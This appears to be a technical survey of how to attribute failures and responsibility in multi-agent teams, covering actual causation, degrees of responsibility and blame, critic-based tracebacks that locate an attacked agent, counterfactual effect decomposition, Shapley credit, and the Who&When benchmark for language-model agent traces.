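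Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when each of several events would have been enough to produce it. The but-for test used in law, under which an event is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it, fails in such cases. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* gives the example of two arsonists who drop matches in a dry forest, where either match alone would have burned it down. Neither arsonist passes the but-for test, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody caused the fire.

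Their solution, a definition of actual causation, starts with a model made of variables and equations that describe how each variable depends on the others. For the rejected report, let $R$ be 1 if the researcher's figure is wrong, $A$ be 1 if the analyst's is, and $F$ be 1 if the client rejects the report. Then $F = \max(R, A)$. An event $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

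1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some setting of other variables, $W$, under which (a) changing $X$ would prevent the outcome, and (b) keeping $X = x$ would still produce it. Part (b) must hold even if only some of the variables in $W$ take their new values and any of the remaining variables return to their actual values.
3. The event contains nothing unnecessary. If a dropped match caused a fire, "dropping a match and sneezing" does not count as the cause.

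To test whether the researcher's mistake is a cause, suppose the analyst's figure had been right, so $A = 0$. The report then fails if $R = 1$ and succeeds if $R = 0$, so the researcher's mistake is an actual cause. By the same argument, so is the analyst's.

Part (b) rules out mistakes that never took effect. Suppose two researchers send wrong figures, and the writer uses whichever arrives first. The late message would have spoiled the report if the early one had never been sent, so it passes part (a). But if the model has a variable for whether the writer used the late figure, its actual value is 0. Part (b) requires the late message to spoil the report even with that variable held at 0, which is impossible, so only the early message is a cause. An investigator can reach this conclusion only if the trace shows which message the writer used.

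Whether something counts as a cause always depends on the causal model. Halpern and Pearl regard this as an advantage because it makes people argue about which model best describes the situation. A fire needs oxygen, but an investigator who takes oxygen for granted and leaves it out of the model cannot identify it as a cause. Similarly, an investigator whose model contains only the agents' actions cannot identify their instructions as the cause.

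In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) later allowed investigators to hold other variables only at their actual values. Under this version, the two mistakes in the rejected report are a cause only when taken together. That answer may be more useful to an operator because it lists the mistakes that someone has to correct together.

The modified definition also removes a strange result for teams that vote. Suppose 17 of 19 agents vote for a wrong answer and 2 vote for the right one. Under the earlier definition, the two agents that voted correctly are causes of the wrong answer winning if a third answer was available, even if nobody chose it, but not if there were only two answers. This is because eight of the 17 could have chosen the third answer. The wrong answer would then lead it by 9 votes to 8, and either of the two agents could have forced a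 tie by switching to the third answer. The modified definition does not allow this scenario, because those eight agents actually voted for the wrong answer. Halpern acknowledges that he knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one.

### How much each cause matters

Actual causation gives a yes or no answer. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, extend it to a degree of responsibility. For an event that is an actual cause, the degree is

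$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that event alone. An event that is not a cause has degree 0.

Their example is a vote among eleven people. If the result is 6–5, each of the six yes-voters could have changed it alone, so $k = 0$ and each has responsibility 1. If the result is 11–0, five others would have to switch before any one voter could change the result alone, so $k = 5$ and each voter has responsibility 1/6.

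In the rejected report, correcting either agent's mistake would change the outcome only if one other mistake were also corrected, so each has responsibility 1/2. In the earlier trace, the wrong figure reached the public only because the researcher misstated it and the verifier missed it. Correcting either mistake would have kept the wrong figure from the public, so each has responsibility 1. The labellers who disagreed over steps 3 and 5 had each chosen one of two equally important causes.

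These numbers aren't shares of a whole, since the eleven voters' degrees add up to 11/6 and the six voters' degrees add up to 6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) makes the related point that the degree does not behave like a probability. A degree of 1/6 does not mean there is a one-in-six chance that an agent caused the failure.

Low degrees of responsibility can also hide a shared cause. Suppose eleven agents all vote for a wrong answer because of a faulty model update, and none would have done so without the update. Each agent has responsibility 1/6, so none stands out. If the investigator adds the update to the causal model as a variable, it has responsibility 1, because undoing it would have changed every vote. When many agents each have a low degree of responsibility, a shared cause is worth looking for.

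### Responsibility over many steps

Unlike voters, who act once, agents in a team act repeatedly, and one changed action can alter what the others see and do afterwards. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) extends actual causation to this setting. It combines structural equations like those above with a decision process in which every agent acts on a partial view of the situation, and their joint action, together with chance, determines the next situation. An investigator can then ask what would have happened in the same run if an agent had acted differently and the chance events had stayed the same.

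Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic argue that an agent's responsibility should reflect the number of actual causes it takes part in, and that it matters whether an agent can manipulate its own degree of responsibility. For example, if a researcher agent makes one mistake that is enough to ruin a report, Chockler and Halpern's formula gives that mistake a responsibility of 1. If the agent makes two mistakes that are each enough to ruin the report, the formula gives each a responsibility of 1/2. An operator who judged agents by the mistake with the highest responsibility would therefore rate the agent as less responsible when it made two mistakes than when it made one.

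In simulations, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic compared several definitions of actual causation and found that the choice of definition affected how much responsibility agents received. Two investigators with the same complete record could therefore assign responsibility differently if they used different definitions.

Finding the causes can take a lot of computation because there can be many combinations of changed actions to check. Five agents that each act ten times take 50 actions. Even with only one alternative to each action, there are 50 ways to change one action, 1,225 ways to change two and 19,600 ways to change three. Halpern proved that checking whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete under his modified definition, so no known method is fast in every case. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou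 and Radanovic, 2023) uses Monte Carlo tree search to concentrate on the more promising combinations of changes, then calculates the agents' degrees of responsibility from the causes found.

Testing a combination of changes to language-model agents' actions usually requires rerunning part of the team, perhaps several times because the results vary. An investigator may be able to test only single changes and a few pairs. If none of these makes the run succeed, the failure may still have a cause that involves three or more actions.

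### Failures that no agent made alone

Suppose the researcher is told to give amounts in thousands of dollars, while the analyst is told that all amounts are in dollars. The researcher writes 84,000, the analyst reads it as $84,000, and the report is wrong by a factor of a thousand. Both agents followed their instructions, so there is no first deviation.

Either agent could have prevented the failure by acting differently, so each agent's action is an actual cause with responsibility 1. The mismatch in the instructions is too, if the causal model includes it. The mismatch is the better target for repair, because telling the researcher to write in dollars would fix this report but could break the work of another agent that still expects thousands.

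Qi and colleagues describe research that classifies faults in the handover between agents, such as missing data or a shift in what a term refers to. Other research places root causes at the level of the agent, the workflow or the platform that runs it. Qi and colleagues criticise most existing attribution methods for assuming that each failure has a single cause. They also warn against confusing the point where a failure becomes visible, the event that triggered it and the agent or component responsible for it. In the example of the report with mismatched units, the failure would become visible in the published figure, the trigger would be the analyst's reading of 84,000, and the conflicting instructions would be responsible.

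Training can create the same kind of conflict. Robots trained together might all learn to pass each other on the left, while those from a separate training run learn to pass on the right. Each group works well alone. When an operator mixes the groups, two robots from different groups block each other when they meet in a corridor, although both are using policies that earned high rewards in training. Replacing either robot with another from its own group doesn't fix the problem.

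Causes in training, instructions or design usually come before the first entry in a trace, so an investigator who searches only the trace will find a later event. Chen and colleagues tested possible causes by changing a step and restarting the run from there. They watched only the next three steps, partly because the system's design could make the run fail later anyway. A successful test shows that the change improved the agents' behaviour within those steps, but it does not prove that the original step was a decisive error.

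An investigator can learn more about design by comparing many runs. Halpern distinguishes actual causation, which concerns particular events, from type causation, which concerns general statements such as "smoking causes lung cancer". "This wording produces unit errors" is a statement of the second kind. Suppose an operator assigns 200 similar tasks at random to two versions of the instructions, and 30 of 100 runs fail with the old wording compared with 10 of 100 with the new one. If the new wording never causes a failure that the old wording would have avoided, the chance that a failed run under the old wording would have succeeded under the new one is about

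$$\frac{0.30 - 0.10}{0.30} \approx 0.67.$$

The wording therefore caused about 20 of the 30 failures. The comparison doesn't show which 20, so an investigator still has to examine the trace of a particular failure to explain it.

### Cause and blame

Someone can cause harm without being to blame for it. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor whose treatment kills a patient because of a side effect the doctor didn't know about. The treatment caused the death, and the doctor's degree of responsibility may be 1, but blame also depends on what the doctor knew, or should have known, beforehand.

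They define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility,

$$\text{blame} = \sum_{s} P(s)\, r(s),$$

where $s$ runs over the situations that seemed possible before the action, $P(s)$ is the probability of each, and $r(s)$ is the responsibility the action would have in it. Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, for example, and only one rifle is loaded with live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

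The verifier in the revenue trace had responsibility 1, but its degree of blame depends on the information available to it. If 5 percent of the figures it receives are wrong and nothing made this one look suspicious, its degree of blame for approving the draft without a check is 0.05. If an automatic warning had raised the probability of an error to 60 percent, its degree of blame would be 0.6.

Chockler and Halpern note that what someone should have known may matter more than what they did know. If the verifier's instructions required it to open the annual report, it should have known the figure was wrong, and its degree of blame rises to 1. If the developers had given it no way to open the report, its blame would stay at 0.05. The investigator could then apply the same calculation to the developers' decision to rely on that check, using what they knew or should have known at the time.

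These definitions leave out intentions and the other options a person had, so they do not settle moral responsibility. They still help an investigation by separating the decision about what to fix from the decision about who should answer for the failure. Fixing the verifier may prevent the next failure whatever the verifier's degree of blame, while accountability is a question about the people who built and ran the team of agents.

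## Finding the first faulty agent in teams trained by reinforcement learning

Shefin and colleagues use the agents' policies and the critic to look for the first faulty agent, which they call Patient-0. Stage 1 of their method checks each agent separately and selects the first one whose policy becomes unusually sensitive to small changes in the agent's observations. Stage 2 uses the critic to check whether a teammate disturbed that agent and, if so, selects the teammate instead.

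### Stage 1: nudging each agent's observation

Stage 1 starts from a cost for each agent $i$,

$$J_i(o) = -\log \pi_i(a^* \mid o),$$

where $o$ is what the agent observes, $\pi_i$ is its policy and $a^*$ is the action it currently prefers. The cost is near zero when the policy is almost certain to choose $a^*$ and grows as that choice becomes less certain. The test changes the observation by a small amount $\eta$, keeps $a^*$ fixed, and compares the new cost with a straight-line forecast:

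$$\mathcal{L}_i(\eta) = J_i(o+\eta) - \left[J_i(o) + \nabla J_i(o)^\top \eta\right].$$

The bracketed expression is the value the cost would have if it kept changing at its present rate. The remainder $\mathcal{L}_i$ therefore shows how sharply the cost bends near the current observation.

Suppose a robot can go or wait, and goes with probability $1/(1+e^{-4o})$, where $o$ is a single sensor reading. When going is the more likely action, the robot's cost is $J(o) = \log(1+e^{-4o})$. At $o = 0.1$ it goes with probability 0.60, so a small change in the reading could reverse its decision. Raising the reading by 0.2 lowers the cost from 0.513 to 0.263, but the tangent line at $o = 0.1$ predicts 0.192, so the remainder is about 0.07. At $o = 2$ the robot is almost certain to go, and the same increase leaves a remainder of about 0.00008.

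Runs without faults show the normal range of remainders for each agent. During a failure, the first agent to go well outside its own range becomes the first suspect, so a single false alarm can point to the wrong agent. If each healthy agent had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm at each step, independent across agents and steps, there would be a 33 percent chance of at least one false alarm among four healthy teammates within ten steps.

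Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, designed the test for single agents, to catch an attacker who alters what the agent observes. Such an attacker searches for a small change that makes the agent prefer a different action, and Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen argue that this search tends to end at observations where the cost function curves differently from usual. The test needs only one gradient and two evaluations of the policy. The robot example used a fixed nudge, but their formula makes the nudge larger where the cost function is flatter, which could narrow or even reverse the difference between the example's two readings.

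Shefin and colleagues simulated a different attack, which replaces an agent's actions but not its observations. The attacked agent receives unusual observations only after its bad action has changed the surroundings, and its teammates may observe the change at the same time. This is probably one reason a teammate sometimes crosses its threshold first.

### Stage 2: tracing the alarm back through the critic

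The critic's estimate $Q_i$ is higher when things go better for agent $i$, so $-Q_i$ can serve as a cost. Let $g_{ij}$ be the first derivative of this cost with respect to teammate $j$'s action, and $H_{ij}$ the second derivative. The first derivative measures how fast agent $i$'s cost changes as $j$'s action changes, and the second measures whether that rate is itself rising or falling. Shefin and colleagues combine them as

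$$D_{ij} = g_{ij}^\top H_{ij}\, g_{ij}.$$

When $D_{ij}$ is positive, agent $i$ amplifies $j$'s deviations, because each further bit of deviation does more harm than the last. When it is negative, the harm levels off. For example, suppose the action is a single number, the first derivative is 2, and the teammate deviates by 0.5. The first derivative alone predicts that the harm rises by 1. A second derivative of 3 adds ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 0.375, for a total of 1.375, which is more than twice the total of 0.625 with a second derivative of −3.

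Stage 2 then gives each teammate $j$ a score for its influence on the suspect $i$:

$$I_{j\to i} = \sum_{t=t^*-K}^{t^*} \omega(t^*-t)\;\mathbf{1}\{D_{ij}^t > 0\}\;\left|\mathcal{L}_j^t - \bar{\mathcal{L}}_j\right|.$$

Here $t^*$ is the alarm time, $K$ is the number of earlier steps to include, and $\omega$ gives recent steps more weight. The middle term is 1 if $D_{ij}$ is positive at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The last term is the distance between $j$'s Stage 1 reading and its normal average. A teammate scores high if it was behaving unusually when its deviations were being amplified at the suspect.

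The traceback uses these scores as follows:

1. Start from the agent that Stage 1 flagged.
2. Score every other agent's influence on it.
3. Move to the agent with the highest score and repeat.
4. Stop if the highest score is negligible or belongs to an agent already in the chain. The last agent added to the chain is the suspected source.

Suppose delivery robot B sets off the alarm, and the traceback covers three seconds, weighted 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Robot A's readings differ from normal by 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and its influence on B is amplified in the first and last seconds, so A scores 0.25 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.6. Robot C's readings differ from normal by 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, but its influence on B is amplified only in the middle second, so C scores 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Because A scores higher, the search moves from B to A, and it ends there if no other robot has much influence on A. Without the critic's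 information, all three seconds would count for both robots, and C would score higher than A, 1.03 to 0.90.

The search can stop too early when agents affect each other. For example, if C disturbs A, A disturbs B, and B's strong reaction disturbs A again, B might have the highest score for influence on A. The search would then stop at A, because B is already in the chain, and never reach C.

### An episode in which the wrong agent was flagged first

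In one of Shefin and colleagues' examples, five agents, numbered 0 to 4, played Simple Spread, a simulated game in which agents have to coordinate their movements to reach a set of landmarks. The attack controlled agent 3's actions from step 5 to step 8.

Agent 1 crossed its threshold first, at step 7. The readings of agents 0 and 2 rose but stayed below their thresholds, and agent 3's reading changed comparatively little during the attack. An operator who relied on Stage 1 would have isolated agent 1 and left agent 3 under attack. The traceback examined the last few steps before the alarm, found that agents 0, 2 and 3 had all influenced agent 1, and correctly identified agent 3.

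The episode also shows that the paper uses "Patient-0" in two ways. Shefin and colleagues define it as the first agent to enter a fragile state, which could describe agent 1, but they count an answer as correct only if it names the agent they attacked. Operators will usually find it more useful to know which agent was attacked.

### The graph of spread

Shefin and colleagues also draw a "contagion graph" of each episode, with arrows from agents to the teammates they disturbed. Each arrow shows the average strength of the influence, the percentage of steps in which the influence was both strong and amplified, and the time between the two agents' alarms. An arrow appears only if its overall score is at least a set fraction, such as half, of the highest score among arrows into the same agent.

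The formal definition considers arrows only from agents with earlier alarms to agents with later ones. Taken literally, it would leave out the arrow from agent 3 to agent 1 if agent 3's alarm came after agent 1's or never came. Shefin and colleagues avoid this problem in their worked examples by looking instead at the last five steps before the disturbed agent's alarm.

Each agent in the graph also has an "instability occupancy", the number of steps from the first time its reading exceeds the threshold to the last, counting both. This measures persistence, but it doesn't distinguish readings that stay above the threshold from readings that exceed it occasionally. An agent that exceeds its threshold only at steps 7, 8 and 20 has an occupancy of 14, the same as one that exceeds it at every step from 7 to 20.

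### How often it names the right agent

Shefin and colleagues tested the method on Simple Spread with three and five agents, and on a StarCraft II battle in which three agent-controlled units fought three opponents. They trained the teams with two algorithms, MADDPG and HATRPO. MADDPG learns a critic that takes in every agent's action, as Stage 2 requires. HATRPO, which limits how much each training update can change a policy, learns only how good a situation is. For HATRPO teams, the researchers therefore fitted a separate critic to recorded runs after training.

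The experiments started from 500 episodes for each version of Simple Spread and 100 for StarCraft II. Each episode yielded two variants for every ordered pair of agents. One agent in the pair was attacked when its influence on the other was high in the first variant, and when it was low in the second. This produced 6,000 variants for three-agent Simple Spread, 20,000 for the five-agent version and 1,200 for StarCraft II.

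| Game | Training | Stage 1 correct | Wrong first flags corrected | Correct after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | MADDPG | 95.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | HATRPO | 99.1% | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | MADDPG | 88.1% | 40.1% | 92.8% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | HATRPO | 98.9% | 48.6% | 99.2% |
| StarCraft II, 3 agents | MADDPG | 84.0% | 70.8% | 88.2% |
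| StarCraft II, 3 agents | HATRPO | 94.8% | 67.7% | 98.3% |

Stage 1 contributes most of the method's performance. It is more accurate for teams trained with HATRPO in every game, which Shefin and colleagues attribute to smoother policies that give cleaner readings. An operator therefore can't assume that accuracy measured on one team will hold for a team trained differently, even on the same task.

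The correction rates look less impressive when compared with random guessing. If the first flag in a team of three is known to be wrong, picking one of the other two agents at random is right 50 percent of the time, compared with 67 to 71 percent for the traceback. In a team of five, a random pick is right 25 percent of the time, compared with 40 to 49 percent for the traceback. By this standard, the five-agent results are at least as good as the three-agent ones, although the paper treats 40.1 percent as a weak result. The traceback's task is also harder than the random guess, because it has no advance information about which flags are wrong.

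The StarCraft II result with MADDPG needs the most caution. If Stage 2 had corrected 70.8 percent of all the errors and left every correct flag alone, accuracy would have risen from 84.0 to about 95 percent. It rose only to 88.2. The correction rate covers only cases in which a disturbed teammate raised the first alarm, so other kinds of error may account for the gap. Stage 2 may also have replaced some correct answers with wrong ones. The paper does not separate these possibilities, so the combined accuracy is the better guide to what an operator would get. (The paper's text also gives a correction rate of 76.9 percent for StarCraft II, which does not appear in its table.)

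Instability occupancy distinguished the two kinds of attack better than team reward did. The high-influence attack produced the longer instability in 71.3 to 82.4 percent of pairs in Simple Spread, but in StarCraft II it did so in only 54.5 percent with MADDPG and 59.7 percent with HATRPO. A measure based on the critic's value estimates did worse in all six settings, scoring between 45.7 and 72.1 percent.

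Oddly, StarCraft II has the weakest link between influence and instability but the highest correction rates. Shefin and colleagues' explanation is that the game's agents affect each other strongly and in a clear pattern, so the traceback can succeed even with noisy readings. Having only two other agents to choose from may also have helped.

The experiment also can't show whether the second derivative is worth calculating. The high-influence moments had both a large first derivative and a positive $D$, while the low-influence moments had neither, so the first derivative alone might explain the difference. A traceback that used only the first derivative would have been a useful comparison.

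### What the method requires

The method assumes that the faults in each episode start with a single agent. If two agents fail independently, Stage 1 still flags only one as the first suspect and the traceback follows only one chain, so an operator might repair one fault and miss the other. Shefin and colleagues leave this case to future work, but an operator could run a separate traceback from each alarm.

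It also needs access to each agent's policy and a critic with usable derivatives with respect to every agent's action. StarCraft II agents choose from a list of actions, so the derivatives require a smooth approximation of those choices. A critic from training may not match the deployed team. On Interstate 24, for example, it would cover eight agents rather than 67. An operator could fit a new critic to recorded runs, as Shefin and colleagues did for HATRPO. But this critic might be inaccurate for the unusual combinations of actions that matter during a fault, because normal runs contain few of them.

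The tests involved at most five agents and a deliberate, harmful action. A slow sensor drift might disturb the faulty agent so little that its Stage 1 reading stays normal. That agent's influence score would then be close to zero, however much its teammates reacted. The results table also gives no false-alarm rate, so the accuracy figures apply only after an operator knows something has failed.

Shefin and colleagues did not compare their method with another way of finding the first faulty agent, arguing that earlier detectors address a different problem. But a detector that predicts teammates' actions, such as Kazari and colleagues', could identify the agent whose behaviour first became improbable. It might do well here, because the simulated attack changes actions directly. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether using derivatives works better than this simpler approach.

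### Measuring an action's effect through other agents

The first faulty agent may have had little to do with how the run ended. One way to find out is to calculate how the same run would probably have ended if an agent had acted differently. The total counterfactual effect of changing one action to $a$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_a \mid \tau] - Y(\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is the recorded run, $Y(\tau)$ its outcome (1 for success and 0 for failure) and $Y_a$ the outcome after the change. An effect of 0.8 on a failed run means that the change would have given it an 80 percent chance of success.

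Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, point out that the total effect can be misleading. Their main example is a simulated hospital in which an AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician can override it. Suppose the AI recommends treatment C and the patient does badly. Recommending E might have saved the patient because E is a better treatment, or because the clinician would have rejected E and chosen something else. The total effect could be equally large in both cases.

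To separate these explanations, the method compares three versions of the run:

- **The recorded run:** the AI recommends C and the treatment fails.
- **The changed run:** the AI recommends E, and both the AI and the clinician respond as they normally would.
- **The mixed run:** the AI recommends C and repeats its recorded actions, but the clinician acts as in the changed run.

The effect through the clinician is the outcome of the mixed run minus the outcome of the recorded run. If the patient recovers in the mixed run, the clinician's response was enough to produce the benefit. In a larger team, an investigator can measure the effect through any group of agents in the same way.

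The calculation also has to keep chance events the same across runs. For each sample, the algorithm draws a set of chance events that fits the recorded run, simulates the changed run with those events, and copies the selected agents' actions into the mixed run. Triantafyllou and colleagues averaged 100 samples for each effect.

Records alone don't fully determine the answer. For example, if a robot turns left half the time whether it receives a "hurry" or a "wait" message, the records can't show whether a robot that turned left after "hurry" would also have turned left after "wait" with the same random draw. The method assumes "noise monotonicity", which means that the possible values of each variable have a fixed order and a higher random draw never produces a value lower in that order. Under this assumption, the same draw would produce the same turn after either message.

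In a simulated game with six agents and a known causal model, the estimates stayed fairly accurate when the investigators were slightly wrong about the agents' policies, but assuming the wrong order of values could make them much less accurate. An investigator of a real team usually cannot check the order.

In the hospital simulation, Triantafyllou and colleagues examined alternative AI recommendations that would have raised the chance of success by more than 0.8. Even when the clinician's trust in the AI was fairly high, close to 40 percent of these recommendations had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician alone. An investigator who looked only at total effects would have credited the AI with a benefit that the clinician could have produced without its recommendation.

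### Dividing the effect between agents and surroundings

A follow-up by Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divides the total effect between the agents' later behaviour and the surroundings:

$$\text{total effect} = \text{effect through all agents} - \text{reverse effect through the surroundings}.$$

The reverse effect is the change in the outcome when the investigator starts from the changed run and removes the new action's influence on the surroundings, while every agent keeps its new responses. If the new action improved the outcome through its influence on the surroundings, removing that influence makes the outcome worse. The reverse effect is then negative, so subtracting it increases the total.

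In one failed treatment, overriding the AI at step 10 would have given the patient an 82 percent chance of success. The later responses of the AI and the clinician accounted for 37.4 percentage points of this effect (45.6 percent of the total), and the change in the patient's condition accounted for the other 44.6 points (54.4 percent).

When success requires changes in both the agents and their surroundings, the percentages assigned to each depend partly on the order of the calculation. Suppose treatment succeeds only if the patient's condition improves and the clinician responds to the improvement. The clinician's response alone would not be enough, so the effect through the agents is 0. Removing the improvement from the changed run turns success into failure, so the reverse effect is −1. The formula therefore assigns the whole effect to the surroundings. An investigator who measured the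 surroundings first and gave the agents the rest would assign the whole effect to the agents.

Triantafyllou and colleagues then divide the agents' part among the individual agents using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory whose shares always add up to the total. Measuring each agent's effect separately does not work, because the separate effects may not add up to it. Across 8,728 alternative actions in the hospital simulation, the discrepancies reached 95 percent.

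They suggest that the result could help apportion blame. The clinician in the example might reasonably have predicted how a treatment would affect the patient but not how the AI would respond to the override. Leaving out the AI's responses would reduce the clinician's share of the blame from 100 to 73.5 percent.

The scores may be less useful for teams with a coordinator. In another experiment, a language-model planner gave instructions to two robots trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers made one robot pick up the wrong object, and the planner responded by sending it to a different destination. The planner received a score of zero because it could affect the surroundings only through the robots. An investigator could therefore overlook a planner that issued a bad instruction.

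Shefin and colleagues' traceback finds a suspect without anyone having to propose a better action. These counterfactual methods need a specific action to change and a model that can simulate the consequences, so they are more useful for checking a suspect than for finding one. Triantafyllou and colleagues' experiments used small teams and at most a few dozen steps, and the amount of computation grows with team size and the number of steps.

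### Shapley values as a measure of credit

For a team $N$ of $n$ agents, the Shapley value of agent $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $v(S)$ is the result that a group of agents $S$ achieves. In other words, agents join the group one at a time, and $\phi_i$ is the average change when agent $i$ joins, taken over every possible order.

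The same formula can divide up a loss. Suppose robots A and B make ten deliveries late on a day when A's sensor is faulty. In simulation, two deliveries are late if only A behaves as it did that day, four if only B does, and ten if both do. A adds 2 late deliveries when it is counted first and 10 − 4 = 6 when it is counted second, so its share is the average, 4. B adds 4 or 10 − 2 = 8, so its share is 6. B gets the larger share even though it was only reacting to A, because the shares measure how much each robot's behaviour contributed to the delays, not where the fault began.

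Most work on Shapley values in reinforcement learning has a purpose other than finding faulty agents. *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses them to divide a team's reward during training, so that each agent learns from its own contribution. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) continues this work. *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021) uses them to explain trained teams, but warns that they give only an agent's average contribution to the reward and can't explain a single episode or action. Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the Shapley formula to one recorded run.

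The computation required also rises quickly with team size. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the calculation involves $2^n - 1$ possible groups for $n$ agents. Five agents form 31 groups, while the 67 agents on Interstate 24 would form about 1.5 × 10²⁰. For larger teams, investigators have to estimate the Shapley values from a random sample of groups.

Newer work has made such explanations faster to produce and easier to read, but has made less progress on locating faults. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) combines a causal model with Shapley values and presents its explanations in plain language, taking an average of 0.79 seconds per dataset on an ordinary processor. As evidence that it attributes outcomes accurately, Weinberg cites the scores' average size (5.07) and small variation. Neither measures whether the scores went to the right agents. Testing that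 would require cases with a known answer, such as the attacks planted by Shefin and colleagues.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) describes methods for summarising how agents cooperate and for answering questions such as when an agent will do something or why it did not. In user studies, people answered questions about the agents' behaviour more accurately with these explanations. An operator could use them to judge whether a suspected agent's action was normal for its policy, but would still need another method to identify which agent to suspect.

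## Finding the faulty step in teams of language-model agents

An investigator can query the policies and critic of a team trained by reinforcement learning, but usually has only the trace of a language-model team. The task is to read the trace of a failed run and identify the agent and step responsible. Researchers compare a method's answers with labels from human experts. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the method identifies the exact step labelled, and agent accuracy is the share in which it identifies the labelled agent. Agent accuracy is usually higher because a team has only a few agents and each may act many times.

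### Who&When and its first scores

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defined the task and introduced a benchmark for it, Who&When. The benchmark contains 184 failed runs on questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning. Experts labelled the earliest decisive error in each run. In 126 runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled the team automatically, and the traces average about 9 steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team, and their traces have 5 to 130 steps, according to *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026).

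The benchmark came with three ways to prompt a language model to find the mistake. In the all-at-once method, the model receives the whole trace and identifies the agent and step at fault. In the step-by-step method, it receives one step at a time and judges whether that step contains the mistake, stopping at the first "yes". In binary search, it chooses the half of the trace it judges more likely to contain the mistake, then repeats the process on that half until one step is left.

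Step-by-step prompting and binary search can't recover from a wrong answer. If a model wrongly flags 5 percent of sound steps, it has a 60 percent chance of getting past ten sound steps and a 21 percent chance of getting past thirty. A binary search through 64 steps takes six questions, so a model that answered each one correctly 80 percent of the time would reach the right step in only 26 percent of runs.

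The first scores were low. Chen and colleagues cite original results in which GPT-4o identified the faulty agent 51 to 54 percent of the time and the faulty step 12.5 to 13.5 percent of the time. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the all-at-once prompt found the faulty step in 13 to 16 percent of the short traces, while random guessing found it in 19 percent. On the long traces, the prompt found it in 5 percent and random guessing in 4 percent.

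### Scores in October 2026

Newer models find the faulty step much more often. Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested twelve models with the step-by-step prompt in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact step in 52.4 percent of the short traces, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3 percent of the long ones. Claude Opus 5 identified the right agent in 82.1 percent of the long traces. In the figures Wang and colleagues collected, none of the three original prompts found the step in more than 27.4 percent of short traces or 6.9 percent of long ones.

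The new percentages seem to come from only 63 short and 28 long traces, about half of each part of the benchmark, because they all correspond to whole numbers of traces out of 63 or 28. The three best results would then be 33 of 63 for the step on short traces (95 percent range roughly 40 to 64 percent), 11 of 28 for the step on long traces (24 to 58 percent), and 23 of 28 for the agent (64 to 92 percent).

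Claude Opus 4.8 found the faulty step in only one more long trace than GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 did, a difference of 3.6 percentage points, so these results can't show which model is best. Even the bottom of the range for long traces is more than three times the old 6.9 percent, so the improvement since 2025 is too large to be chance. But some of it may come from memorization, because Who&When has been public since 2025 and newer models may have been trained on its labels.

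### What small models compute but leave out of their answers

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a model can hold information about the faulty step that doesn't reach its answer. They ran seven open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, over the traces and saved each model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) at the end of every step. They then trained a probe, which is a simple weighted sum:

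$$s(x) = w^\top \hat{x} + b.$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the list of activations at one point in the network, rescaled to a standard range. The probe learns the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from traces with labelled faulty steps. It scores every step of a new trace and picks the one with the highest score.

On short traces, the probes found the right step in 37 to 48 percent of cases, compared with 11 to 24 percent for each model's best prompt. On long traces, the probes scored 18 to 29 percent and the best prompts 4 to 18 percent. On short traces, a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model did about as well as the answers of leading commercial models, which were right in 43 to 52 percent of cases.

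The probes had an advantage in this comparison because, unlike the prompted models, they were trained on labelled failures. A probe could learn that mistakes tend to come early, or that the browsing agent makes most of them, without detecting anything wrong in the step. Training a probe on only each step's position and agent would measure how much of the score comes from such patterns.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the models can use the information. Zheng and colleagues identified two groups of attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier text. The first group focused mostly on the faulty step, and the second most influenced the step number in the answer. Their method, grafting, takes a vote among the first group to select a step, then pushes the second group towards that step. For all seven models, step accuracy was higher than with any prompt, on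 both short and long traces. But agent accuracy sometimes fell. For Qwen 7B on long traces, it was 32 percent, compared with 64 percent for the model's best prompt.

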